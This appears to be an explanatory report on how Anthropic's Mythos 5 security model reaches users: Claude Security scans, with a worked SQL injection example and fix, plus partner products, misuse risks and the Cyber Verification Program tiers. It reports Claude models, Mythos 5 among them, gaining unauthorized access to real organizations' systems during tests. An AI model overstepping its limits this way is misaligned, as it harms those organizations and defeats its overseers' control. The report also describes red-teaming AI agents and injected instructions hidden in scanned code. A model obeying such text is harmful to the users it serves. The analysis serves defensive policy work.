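"Licensing" is a fair description of the effect, because a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product will think carefully before refusing a government request. But applicants for a normal license can find out what they must do to qualify. A Spanish water company that wanted Mythos 5 that summer had no list of requirements to meet, and would have needed Anthropic and perhaps the US government to agree.

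### Who was still shut out on 20 August

Just before the August announcement, most defenders still could not use Mythos 5. Even counting all of its roughly 200 members, the Glasswing program reached at most about one in a thousand of the organizations and people that Anthropic had said would probably need such tools.

Even security professionals who had passed Anthropic's checks were limited to Opus and Sonnet. A consultant who tests the defenses of small hospitals might therefore have permission to build exploits with Opus but not with Mythos, the model that was best at it. In June Anthropic promised a trusted access program for Mythos 5, but the program had not opened by 20 August.

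Companies outside Glasswing could scan their code with Claude Security, which ran on an Opus model rather than Mythos. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* also offered security teams open-source reference tools and methods from the Mythos trial. These were useful substitutes, since Mozilla and Cloudflare credited the software around the model heavily. But a small clinic with no security engineer could do little with them. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic program, but had to wait for the company's approval.

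It is less clear whether Glasswing's foreign members regained access. Anthropic's list of Mythos announcements includes the restoration for "a set of US organizations" but no later entry for partners abroad. Some may have regained Mythos 5 privately during July or August. Others may have spent much of the head start with only the older Mythos Preview, or with no Mythos model.

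## How does a Claude Security scan with Mythos 5 work?

Claude Security runs a company's source code through Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with advice on fixing them. When the scans moved to Mythos 5 on 21 August, users picked a repository (a store of code and its past versions) and ran scans by hand or on a schedule. Since October the product has scanned continuously, but the main stages are the same.

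### Connecting the code

An owner of the company's Claude account turns on Claude Security in the settings. The company needs an Enterprise plan, and each user needs a seat that includes Claude Code, according to Anthropic. On plans sold by the seat, the owner must also turn on usage credits, which pay for the scans.

Next, someone connects the code to Claude Security. For GitHub, an owner installs an app and chooses which repositories it may read. For GitLab, Bitbucket or Azure DevOps, a user enters the repository's web address and an access token, which works like a password. A company can also connect a server it runs itself, if the server accepts connections from Anthropic over the internet. In the spring, the product supported only GitHub.com, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security*.

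The user then groups up to eight repositories into a project and chooses the branch (the line of development) to scan in each. For a large repository, Anthropic recommends choosing particular folders to scan. A user can also mark a repository as context only, so that Claude reads it but doesn't report flaws in it. This would suit a shared library that another team already scans.

Companies that require zero data retention, under which Anthropic would keep no customer data, can't use Claude Security. It also stops working if a company manages its own encryption keys. *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises companies to decide which repositories it may scan before they switch it on, since code often contains passwords or customer data.

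### Reading the code and checking the findings

Claude begins by writing a *threat model*, a description of who might attack the software and how they could reach it. It works mostly from the code, so it can miss facts the code doesn't show, such as a firewall in front of the server. The team can correct the threat model and add documents about how the software runs. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Nathan Hunstad, security director at the software company Vanta, as saying that the findings matched his team's priorities once the team had added its own risk policy.

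The first full scan takes several minutes to several hours. Mythos looks for places where outsiders can send data into the program, then follows that data across files and repositories to see what the program does with it. It can also read the history of changes to the code. Other Claude models may do simpler jobs, such as listing the files in a folder.

According to Anthropic, Claude then re-examines each suspected flaw and tries to prove or disprove it. Users see only the findings that pass this check, which is similar to the one in Cloudflare's setup. The check should remove many false alarms, but a Claude model is checking Claude's work, so the same misunderstanding could affect both rounds.

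In August, each finding came with a CWE category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The current list of fields has no separate confidence rating. Instead, Claude explains why it believes the flaw is real and how an attacker would exploit it, and cites the relevant files and lines.

### An example from a clinic's booking site

Suppose a chain of clinics has written its own booking site in the programming language Python. Receptionists log in and search for appointments by the patient's surname, and each should see only the patients of their own clinic. A search passes through three files:

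```python
# routes.py
@app.get("/appointments")
@login_required
def appointments():
    surname = request.args.get("surname", "")
    return jsonify(search.find(current_user.clinic_id, surname))

# search.py
def find(clinic_id, surname):
    name = surname.strip()
    return database.appointments_for(clinic_id, name)

# database.py
def appointments_for(clinic_id, name):
    query = ("SELECT day, time, patient FROM appointments "
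             f"WHERE clinic_id = {clinic_id} AND surname = '{name}'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The first file receives whatever the receptionist typed. The second removes spaces from the start and end, which could be mistaken for a safety check. The third pastes the text between quotation marks in a database query written in SQL.

With an ordinary surname, this works. But someone with a receptionist's login could type `x' OR '1'='1` in the search box. The first quotation mark in that text ends the surname early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query:

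```sql
WHERE clinic_id = 7 AND surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The database returns every row that meets either condition: the patient is called x and belongs to clinic 7, or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the attacker gets the appointments of every patient in the chain. This attack is called *SQL injection*. Claude Security's report might look like this:

| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
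| Title | SQL injection in the appointment search |
| Severity | High |
| Category | CWE-89 (SQL injection) |
| Location | `database.py`, lines 3–5 |
| Evidence | The surname enters in `routes.py`, passes through `search.py` and reaches the query in `database.py` |
| How the attack works | A logged-in user adds a quotation mark and a condition that is always true, and receives the records of all clinics |
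| Why Claude believes it | Nothing between the search box and the query stops the quotation mark from ending the surname |
| How to fix | Send the surname to the database separately from the query |

The severity is high rather than critical because the attacker needs a login. Only the third file has to change:

```python
# database.py
def appointments_for(clinic_id, name):
    query = ("SELECT day, time, patient FROM appointments "
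             "WHERE clinic_id = ? AND surname = ?")
    return db.execute(query, (clinic_id, name)).fetchall()
```

The question marks are placeholders for the two values, which the database now receives separately from the query, so it treats everything in the search box as a surname. Entering `x' OR '1'='1` now searches for a patient with that surname and returns no results. The change also lets receptionists search for O'Brien, whose apostrophe would have broken the old query.

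### How a conventional scanner would do

Anthropic contrasts Claude Security with scanners that search code for known patterns. A simple pattern scanner might flag any database query built from variables. It would catch the faulty line in `database.py`, but it would also flag harmless queries whose variables hold only fixed values. A developer would have to trace the variables in each flagged query to find out whether an outsider can control them.

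This contrast slightly overstates Claude's advantage, because some conventional scanners also follow data between files and could find the clinic's flaw. Conventional scanners have more trouble with mistakes in a program's logic. Suppose the address of a patient's appointment page ends in 123, and any patient who changes it to 124 sees somebody else's appointment. No line of code looks dangerous because the flaw is a missing check, and to find it a scanner has to infer that appointments are private. Hunstad said that Claude Security had found several logic flaws that Vanta's other tools missed.

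Conventional scanners normally give the same result each time they run on the same code, while two Claude scans can find different flaws, so a clean result from one Claude scan is weak evidence that the code is safe. Some conventional scanners also check which outside components a program uses, and could warn the clinics that their copy of CalRead, the calendar library, has a published vulnerability. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, the documentation for its Claude Code plugin, recommends running the plugin alongside such tools.

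### Who writes the patch?

Clicking "Fix" on a finding opens a session in Claude Code to repair that flaw. Companies that don't use the cloud version of Claude Code can copy a prompt into their own installation. Either way, the company's usual models do the repair instead of Mythos. They also run the chat inside each Claude Security project.

A person has had to approve every patch since the product's February preview, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities*. In the clinic example, an engineer would compare the old and new versions of `database.py`, run the site's tests and try a few searches, including the malicious one.

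When the code changes, Claude checks the finding again and marks it fixed if the flaw is gone. This catches a patch that didn't work, but only a later scan or the engineer's review would catch a different flaw that the patch introduced.

### Can AI-written patches be trusted?

Language models often can't repair software flaws, at least difficult ones. The most detailed evidence comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company, which makes a password manager, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. Each repair required changes in several places, and the flaws were new enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

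Each model tried to fix each flaw 540 times, with instructions that were sometimes accurate and sometimes wrong. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the official patch, which left 6,080. Of these, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but also changed the program's behavior in some other way, and 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

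A bad patch for the booking site might delete apostrophes from surnames. That would stop the attack, but receptionists still couldn't find O'Brien. Some patches in the study failed in a similar way, by rejecting valid input along with the malicious kind. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Keith Hoodlet, who worked on the study, as saying that "generating a patch isn't the same as fixing a vulnerability". More than a third of the patches that did close the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code instead of removing it.

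With accurate information about the flaw and its repair, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% with wrong information. In Claude Security, Mythos explains the flaw and a different model usually repairs it, so a better explanation from Mythos could make the repair more likely to succeed. But more than two-thirds of the patches were defective in some way even with accurate guidance, so patches would still need review if Mythos's findings were perfect.

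These rates probably don't apply to ordinary flaws. 1Password chose complicated ones and used the tools' default settings, and critics told it that its constraints may have held the models back. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.8. Anthropic told 1Password that checking patches had become harder than writing them. It recommended testing patches by running the code rather than only reading it, and having experts do the final review.

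Each attempt with Opus 4.8 cost $2.81 on average, including automatic checks. If one attempt in four succeeds, a clean fix costs about $11 in computing. The engineer's time spent identifying the successful attempt will usually cost more than that.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), which is often cited as evidence about patches, tests how models write new code. Veracode takes a working function, replaces part of it with a comment describing what the code should do, and asks a model to fill the gap, as ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* explains. The latest round covered 11 models and 80 tasks, according to Veracode, and GPT-5.5 did best, with 68% of its answers secure. The report's main result was that 44% of tasks produced a vulnerability, which The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) used as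 evidence about patches.

The report is still useful for judging which patches need the closest review, because the results varied by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time, but avoided *cross-site scripting*, in which a website runs an attacker's text as a program in other visitors' browsers, only 15% of the time. A Veracode executive told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch SQL injection, while cross-site scripting often needs a person or more context. The clinic's flaw is therefore one of the easier kinds for an AI model to patch. Veracode sells code-security products, so it benefits from doubts about AI-written code, but 1Password's results also give reason for caution.

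### After the first scan

Claude Security now checks for changes regularly and determines how much to scan based on their size and risk. There is no fixed schedule. In the earlier version, customers chose how often to scan, and Anthropic suggested once a week so that staff had time to deal with the results. A team can still pause a project's scans if the findings pile up.

A user can dismiss a finding as a false positive, an accepted risk, a duplicate or something else, and add a note. If a later scan finds the same issue, Claude matches it to the dismissed finding and keeps it closed. This saves repeated work, but it can hide a problem when circumstances change. If the clinics accepted a flaw on a page that only head office can reach, and then opened the page to patients a year later, somebody would have to remember to reopen the finding.

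If a flaw returns after a fix, it normally appears as a new finding. When Anthropic introduced this tracking in October, Claude reopened the old finding instead.

Companies can send findings to other software in three ways. *Webhooks* are automatic messages that can post each new finding to a chat channel or a task list. The Claude Security API lets programs read findings and mark them as resolved. A connector does the same from within Claude or Claude Code. The spring version also exported findings as spreadsheets or text files, which Anthropic recommended keeping for auditors, but the current support page lists only the three methods above.

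A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker, so companies should be careful about who can read it. Administrators can give each person permission to view findings, to triage them or to manage the whole project. If a project's owner leaves the company, Claude Security assigns the project to someone else, who can then read its findings even without access to the code on GitHub.

### What it costs

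Customers pay only for the tokens Claude uses to run scans, write the threat model, chat about the project and check fixes. Mythos 5.2, which now runs the scans, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic. That is about a third of what Glasswing members paid for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out.

At those prices, a scan that read five million tokens and wrote 250,000 would cost $50. The actual cost is hard to predict because Claude decides how deeply to investigate and may read the same file several times. Companies can set a spending limit for the product and see each project's daily cost.

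Eligible Enterprise customers also get up to $25,000 in free credits a month for two months, ending on 31 December 2026. The full amount would pay for 500 of the $50 scans each month. Customers whose use grows during the offer could face a large bill in January, since continuous scanning carries on after the credits end. Projects with an active schedule in the old version normally switched to continuous scanning automatically when Anthropic moved them to the new one.

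### The Claude Code plugin

The separate Claude Security plugin for Claude Code is available on any paid plan but doesn't provide Mythos scans. It runs on the user's own computer, and its scans count against the plan's usage limits.

| | Hosted Claude Security | Claude Security plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Enterprise | Any paid plan with Claude Code |
| Scanning model | Mythos 5.2 | Models in the user's account |
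| Where it runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's Claude Code session |
| When it scans | Continuously | When the user asks |
| Zero data retention | Not supported | Possible |

The plugin suits a company that can't let Anthropic's servers connect to its code repository, or a developer who wants to check one change before sharing it. It also handles patches more cautiously than a plain coding session. One agent writes the patch in a temporary copy of the code, and another reviews it and runs the project's tests, if there are any. The user receives the patch only if the reviewer concludes that it fixes the flaw, adds no new one and leaves the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. Otherwise, the user gets a note explaining why the patch was withheld. These three checks cover the failures that 1Password counted, though the reviewer is also an AI model and can make mistakes.

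The plugin is meant for code the user trusts. A malicious repository can contain settings that Claude Code will follow, and the plugin adds no barrier between the repository's code and the user's computer. Anthropic advises running the whole session in a sandbox when scanning unfamiliar code.

### From the February preview to December

Anthropic introduced the hosted product in February 2026 as Claude Code Security, in a limited preview that hundreds of organizations tried. They asked for fewer false alarms, faster fixes and regular scans instead of single audits. Anthropic renamed it Claude Security and added scheduled scans when the public beta opened on 30 April, and said that access for Team and Max plans was "coming soon". More than seven months later, the hosted product is still in beta and available only to Enterprise customers.

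The switch to Mythos 5 in August changed little besides the scanning model. A larger redesign on 21 October added continuous scans, editable threat models and projects that span several repositories. Anthropic retired the old version on 23 November. The most recent addition connects Claude Security to GitHub Actions, which runs automatic checks on code. Smith (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, reported on 2 December that Claude Security can now look for flaws in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes not yet merged into the main code. The clinics could then catch a faulty query before it reached the live site.

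### What users have found

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how accurate Claude Security is with a Mythos model. The closest is *I tried doing vulnerability scanning, detection, and remediation all in one go* (2026), which describes a trial of the earlier version by Classmethod, a Japanese technology company. In May, Classmethod used Opus 4.7 to scan a small web application that it had deliberately made vulnerable. The scan took less than five minutes and cost $7.50, but it could start only if the account had at least $600 left to spend. The article then follows a finding through to a merged fix.

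This shows that the process worked and gives a rough idea of the price. It provides little evidence about accuracy, since the application was a single file of a few hundred lines and the author didn't count missed flaws or false alarms. Scanning a large codebase with Mythos could cost much more.

Anthropic's own evidence is more favorable. In October, it said that thousands of organizations had found over a million vulnerabilities with the product since April. Cornelißen notes that nobody has independently checked this figure. It includes months of scans with Opus models, so readers can't tell how much Mythos added. It also doesn't measure how many of the flaws were fixed. Several customers praise the product on Anthropic's website, including one who reported closing flaws "in minutes, not days", but Anthropic chose which comments to publish.

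Cornelißen recommends that companies test the scanner on code whose flaws they know. The clinics could scan an old version of the booking site that still has five flaws they later fixed. If Claude reported four of those flaws and six other problems, three of them real, it would have missed one known flaw and raised three false alarms in ten reports. The clinics could run the scan again to see whether Claude found the missed flaw, and use the two bills to estimate what continuous scanning would cost.

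## Does giving users results instead of the model prevent misuse?

Giving users results instead of the model prevents one important kind of misuse, in which a customer persuades the model to build an attack. It doesn't stop people from misusing the results, and it relies on the companies that run the model for their customers.

Anthropic's argument for the August steps runs roughly as follows:

1. The worst misuse requires a user who can steer the model toward harm.
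2. A product that returns only a set result, such as a patch or an alert, gives its users no way to steer.
3. Many more people can therefore benefit from Mythos 5 without much added danger.

Anthropic wrote that the risk is "much lower" under this arrangement, which might be called output-only access. It didn't write that the risk disappears.

The first premise is plausible. Someone with direct access can keep rewording a refused request until a safety classifier misses it. In an output-only product, the vendor writes the instructions and the customer supplies the material. The clinic chain could submit its booking site and get back a corrected database query, but an employee who wanted a tool for stealing from other clinics would have no way to request it.

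The second premise is only partly true, because customers still influence what the model reads. They choose the code, which can contain comments written for an AI model. In Claude Security, they can also edit the threat model and add documents. These inputs give users much less control than a chat box does, but the vendor has to make sure the model treats them as information and not as instructions.

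Output-only access also suits Mythos 5 because its lead over Anthropic's public models was mostly in building exploits. A product that returns only findings and patches withholds that rarer, more dangerous ability while still letting customers find and fix flaws. But public models can already do much of this work, so a customer who switches from Opus to Mythos may learn of only a few more flaws.

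### The first partner products

In August, Anthropic did not name any of the partners building Mythos 5 into their products. Other vendors could fill in a short form, *Build on Claude Mythos 5*, to find out whether their product looked like a fit. On 9 November, Cisco and IBM announced plans for products that use Mythos. Neither product was generally available yet.

IBM plans to add Mythos to Concert Protect, which companies use to track their vulnerabilities. Le Monde Informatique's *Cisco et IBM vont intégrer Mythos à leurs outils de cybersécurité* (2026) reports that customers would choose code repositories for Mythos to search for unknown flaws, including complex logic errors. The findings would appear alongside those of conventional scanners. Developers would also receive proposed code changes, which they could accept or reject, and security fixes adapted to older versions of open-source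 components. IBM aims to release the integration in early 2027 but warns that the date may change. So far IBM, as a Glasswing member, has used Mythos only for internal research and evaluation.

That plan is close to the repair tool that Anthropic described in August. Cisco's plan is more unusual because it uses Mythos to attack. The company's AI Defense product *red-teams* customers' own AI applications and agents, which means it attacks them with the customers' permission to find weaknesses.

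*Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) describes two kinds of test. A standard test tries a wide range of common attacks in minutes. In an adaptive test, the customer explains in plain language what to look for, and the software studies the target, devises attacks and changes tactics based on how the target responds. Mythos will help plan the adaptive tests and write the inputs that carry out the attacks.

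Suppose the clinics have an AI agent that books appointments by phone. They could ask for a test of whether a caller can get it to reveal another patient's appointment. Mythos might plan a multi-step attempt. The clinics would receive a report of what worked, with recommended follow-up, and could use Cisco's tools to write rules that block similar attempts.

Cisco's customers won't be able to prompt Mythos freely. They may test only registered targets they have permission to test, and each test is tied to a named person. Cisco records every action, and sessions end after a set time or when the customer stops them. Narcisi (2026) reported in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that Cisco expected to offer the feature to selected companies soon but had set no firm date for wider release. AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers at the time.

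Anthropic's argument applies less well to Cisco's plan. The customer doesn't write prompts for Mythos, but does choose a target and an objective, and Mythos then helps attack that target. The result is an account of successful attacks, which is much more sensitive than an alert. The product's safety therefore depends more on making sure the customer owns the target than on hiding the model.

EconoTimes' *Cisco and IBM Plan Distinct Cybersecurity Uses for Claude Mythos* (2026) noted that neither Cisco nor IBM had published performance measurements or customer case studies. Claude Security, which Anthropic runs itself, is still the best working example of giving users only the model's output.

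### The October rules for serving customers

In October Anthropic set out rules for companies that want to use its models for other people's security work with fewer blocks. A company must first join the Cyber Verification Program for its own internal work. It then applies separately for each service or product it wants to offer. Anthropic divides these into three categories:

| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product |
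|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the model | The provider's staff | The provider's software | Possibly the customer |
| What customers receive | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Results from a defensive tool, but no raw output from the model | Possibly the model's raw answers |
| Open to applications? | Yes | Yes, for defensive work and with data retention | Not yet |
| What the applicant must show | How the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive | What the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it | No requirements yet |

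For both of the open categories, the applicant must also name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility by signing off.

A firm that tests small hospitals' defenses would be offering a managed service if its staff ran Mythos, checked the results and gave each hospital a written report. A tool that takes in the hospitals' code and returns patches would be a constrained product. A security chatbot that let the hospitals type their own requests would be unconstrained, and its developer couldn't yet apply. Anthropic's rules follow its August argument fairly closely, since a product is harder to approve when its customers have more control over the model.

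Anthropic aims to review an application in about a week. A company that serves customers without approval breaks the program's terms and can lose its access.

Anthropic also limits constrained products to Defense Access, the program's lowest tier, which covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Developing exploits belongs to a higher tier, so a customer who managed to steer the model behind a constrained product should still run into Anthropic's cyber safeguards. This makes the October arrangement stronger than the August argument, which relied almost entirely on the interface. Anthropic lists no such tier limit for managed services, where the provider's staff stand between the customer and the model.

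It is unclear how Cisco's product fits these rules. Red teaming normally belongs to the higher tier, and customers of a constrained product aren't supposed to direct the model. Cisco was one of the first Glasswing partners and may have a separate agreement with Anthropic.

The rules also create a problem for customers with strict privacy requirements. Anthropic keeps data from constrained products to look for misuse. Some organizations are exempt from data retention, but within the program the exemption covers only their internal work, so a vendor can't extend it to a customer such as a hospital. Anthropic is preparing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. Until that is widely available, a hospital that forbids outside companies from keeping its code may have to do without these products.

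### What an attacker could do with a finding

A dishonest receptionist who saw Claude Security's report on the clinics' booking site would need no further help from Mythos to exploit the flaw, because it is so simple that a good description almost explains how to exploit it.

Flaws that are harder to exploit leave the attacker with more work, and Opus 4.8 was far worse than Mythos 5 at that work on ExploitBench. Withholding Mythos 5 therefore protects more against attacks that are hard to build than against easy ones.

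An attacker who receives only a patch can still find the flaw by comparing the patch with the old code. An alert with no details would reveal less, but it would also give engineers less help in fixing the flaw. Engineers and attackers want much the same details, so Anthropic can't make its reports much safer by shortening them without also making them less useful.

Some security products go further and try to establish which flaws an attacker could really use. A preview feature in IBM's Concert Protect checks this against the customer's own systems, network and user accounts. It could save a security team weeks of work on flaws that don't matter, but the results would be just as useful to an intruder.

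Anthropic replies that Claude Security returns detailed findings about the customer's own code without exposing the model. In a managed service, the provider's staff also review whatever the customer receives. With these measures, fewer people see a finding and it concerns fewer systems, but the finding is just as dangerous.

For private code, that risk seems reasonable. The owner has to know about a flaw to fix it, and a dishonest employee with access to the code could already search it with another model. The clinics would also be accepting the risk on their own behalf, since a leaked report about their booking site would mainly endanger them and their patients.

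### Who has the right to scan the code?

That reasoning works only if customers scan code they are entitled to scan. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for "code you own". To use it, a company connects a repository, which shows that the company controls that copy of the code, but not that it wrote the code or obtained it honestly.

Open-source software makes ownership harder to define. A clinic with a copy of CalRead, the calendar library, in its codebase could scan its own software in good faith and learn of an unknown flaw that exposed every other clinic using the library. A dishonest clinic could keep the flaw secret instead of reporting it privately to the maintainer. It would then have a zero-day that Mythos had found, without having asked the model for anything suspicious.

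Claude Security's terms forbid scans of outside projects, but the rule is only as effective as the checks that enforce it. Anthropic said in August that it and its partners had abuse-prevention measures "to verify the model stays within its intended scope". Those measures don't address customers who scan code they have no right to, because Mythos would still be searching code for flaws, as the product was designed to do.

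Cisco's use of registered targets addresses misuse more directly, provided someone confirms that each target belongs to the customer. Attaching a named person to every test doesn't prevent misuse, but it makes the culprit easier to identify, as does data retention. If a software company discovered that a rival had scanned its stolen code, Anthropic might have records that confirmed it. The prospect of being caught should deter an established business, but it would be much less of a deterrent to a criminal using somebody else's account.

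### Trusting the partners

Output-only access leaves direct access to the model with fewer organizations. In a managed service, the provider's employees prompt Mythos. In a product, the vendor writes the instructions and may hold the results for all of its customers. This is an improvement if the vendor protects its systems better than its customers would, and a security company is probably better at this than a small clinic. But holding everyone's results also makes the vendor a more attractive target, because an intruder at a vendor with 400 customers might find a list of unrepaired flaws for each of them.

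The risk isn't merely theoretical, given the reports of unauthorized access to Mythos in the spring.

Some customers will also be several steps away from Anthropic. A Cisco executive told Narcisi that Cisco's partners, the firms that resell and manage its products, could use Mythos through AI Defense to test every client introducing AI agents. A clinic might then hire a local IT firm that uses Cisco's product, which runs Anthropic's model. If the IT firm tested a system that its client didn't own, Anthropic would depend heavily on Cisco to notice. Anthropic asks applicants who their users are, but its public instructions don't list any identity checks that vendors must run on those users. Any such requirement would have to come from the separate agreement that partners sign.

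Anthropic tries to prevent misuse mainly by approving each product, retaining data and threatening removal. By default, it also requires that people can review cases flagged by its automated safety systems. This last requirement appears to have some effect. Although Amazon is an important partner, Anthropic has largely kept the program off Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support that kind of review.

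Outsiders can't easily judge how much misuse these measures would catch, because Anthropic gave no technical description of the abuse checks in August. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed description could help attackers avoid the checks. But Anthropic did publish how often Fable 5's safeguards flagged attempts to build exploits, and it could release a similar figure for partner products without explaining how every check works. One such figure would be how often testers got a repair tool to produce something other than a patch.

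### When the model itself causes the harm

Anthropic's argument concerns misuse by people, but a model can also do damage that no user intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic identified a fourth case in August. Giving users results instead of the model doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because the harm doesn't depend on what a user types.

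Restricting what the model can access is more relevant here. A product that searches code for flaws needs little access to anything else, but a red-teaming product has to let the model interact with a working system. Cisco told Narcisi that it runs Mythos in a sandbox and controls what the model can access, how it does its work and how it starts additional agents. If Mythos targeted the wrong system during a test, the clinics would rely on those controls and on someone stopping the session in time.

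## What does the Cyber Verification Program allow, and who can join?

The Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals prompt Claude models directly with fewer cyber safeguards, and it has included Mythos since October 2026. Individuals can join the lowest of its three tiers, which is for defensive work, but only organizations can get permission to build attacks.

### One level for everyone

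In August the program was free and gave every member the same reduced safeguards on recent Opus models and Sonnet 5. Writing ransomware remained prohibited for everyone.

The security company ArmorCode was one member. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on 14 August that the company's research and engineering teams would use the access for defensive analysis that might otherwise look like an attack.

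With a single access level, a hospital analyst who occasionally took apart malware got the same permissions as a professional tester who built exploits all day. Anthropic could not make the safeguards both loose enough for the tester and tight enough for the analyst.

### What changed on 6 October

In June and again in August, Anthropic said it would scale up the program and use it to give Mythos-class abilities to many more organizations. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic named the program as the way for security professionals to get it, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post by an applicant.

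The new version of the program opened on 6 October, 46 days after the August announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, while OpenAI had announced two for its own program in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Every tier of Anthropic's program includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models, so Mythos 5.2 was added in November. Mythos 5, the model Anthropic promised in August, isn't included, but members lose little because its successors are at least as capable.

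The program also absorbed Project Glasswing, whose partners had found at least 129,000 flaws by Anthropic's count. Members of either old program don't have to apply again. They keep their existing access on the old terms, and Anthropic assigns them a tier for the newer models.

The biggest change for other defenders, such as a clinic's security team, is probably that they can now read the requirements and apply for Mythos instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them.

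### The three tiers

The table summarizes the rules Anthropic had published by early December. *Penetration testing* means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. An *API key* is a kind of password that lets a program use the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, writing rules that detect intruders, confirming vulnerabilities | Defensive work plus authorized penetration testing and red teaming, and building exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
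| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| User limit | None by default; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days; stricter rules from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks; API keys replaced every seven days | Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
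| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of testing experience | The same, plus authority to test critical systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Many programmers won't need any of the tiers. In October Anthropic said that anyone could use its public models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, a task that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked in June. Analyzing malware or confirming that a flaw is exploitable may still trigger a block.

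Some activity is prohibited in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until its users can't reach it
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

This list omits mass data theft, which the August rules prohibited by name, although Anthropic's general usage policy still applies. The change may reflect the needs of red teams, which sometimes have to show a client that an intruder could copy a database. The program keeps Anthropic's safeguards on other subjects, such as biology.

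The last prohibition will mostly catch careless people, since criminals who are careful won't state a malicious purpose. Anthropic therefore also has to check who is asking and monitor what members do.

### Testing the safeguards

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards matched the tiers by running Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, the test of complete cyber operations. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company builds such tasks by studying a real incident, mapping the attacker's decisions and creating a simulated organization where a model faces similar choices. The model may have to extract a password from a recorded meeting, deceive a simulated employee or move between machines without alerting the defenses. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

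The Hacker News reported the results:

| Access to Opus 5.5 | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the program | 50, all on the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | At most 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

The Defense result is reassuring because it indicates that a thief who took over a hospital analyst's account would get little help with a complete intrusion, at least by asking openly.

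Under Red Team Access, the classifiers provided no protection on these tasks. The 16 failures came from the model's limits, as failures did with the safeguards off. Professional testers need this freedom, but safety in this tier then depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy members, those members protecting their accounts, and monitoring that catches abuse.

Anthropic said that the evaluations "give us confidence" that it can safely offer advanced cyber abilities to more defenders. The results support that conclusion for Defense Access. For Red Team Access, they show that the tier is useful to testers but don't establish that it is safe.

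Every task in the test is an attack, so the results don't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work. A classifier that rejected every request would also have blocked all 50 attacks. Anthropic could measure mistaken blocks with 50 ordinary defensive tasks, such as analyzing a suspicious attachment or reconstructing a break-in from a server's logs.

There is some evidence that false blocks are a problem. In June, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 passed his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8, according to longform.social. Lee was using the public model outside the program, so his experience doesn't show how Defense Access performs. But Anthropic warns approved members that their permitted work may also be blocked.

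The reported results also cover only Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 scores higher on the same benchmark with its safeguards off, so the four attack tasks that got past the Defense safeguards might matter more with that model. Irregular did not design the tasks to test whether an attacker could disguise an intrusion as defensive work.

### A lone maintainer applies

The volunteer who maintains CalRead can apply as an individual, but only for Defense Access. The maintainer first needs a paid Claude plan, such as Pro. The application requires a government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of the security work. Links to public evidence, such as flaws the maintainer has reported, could speed up the review. If Anthropic meets its target, the maintainer will have an answer in two days. Access turns on automatically if the application is approved.

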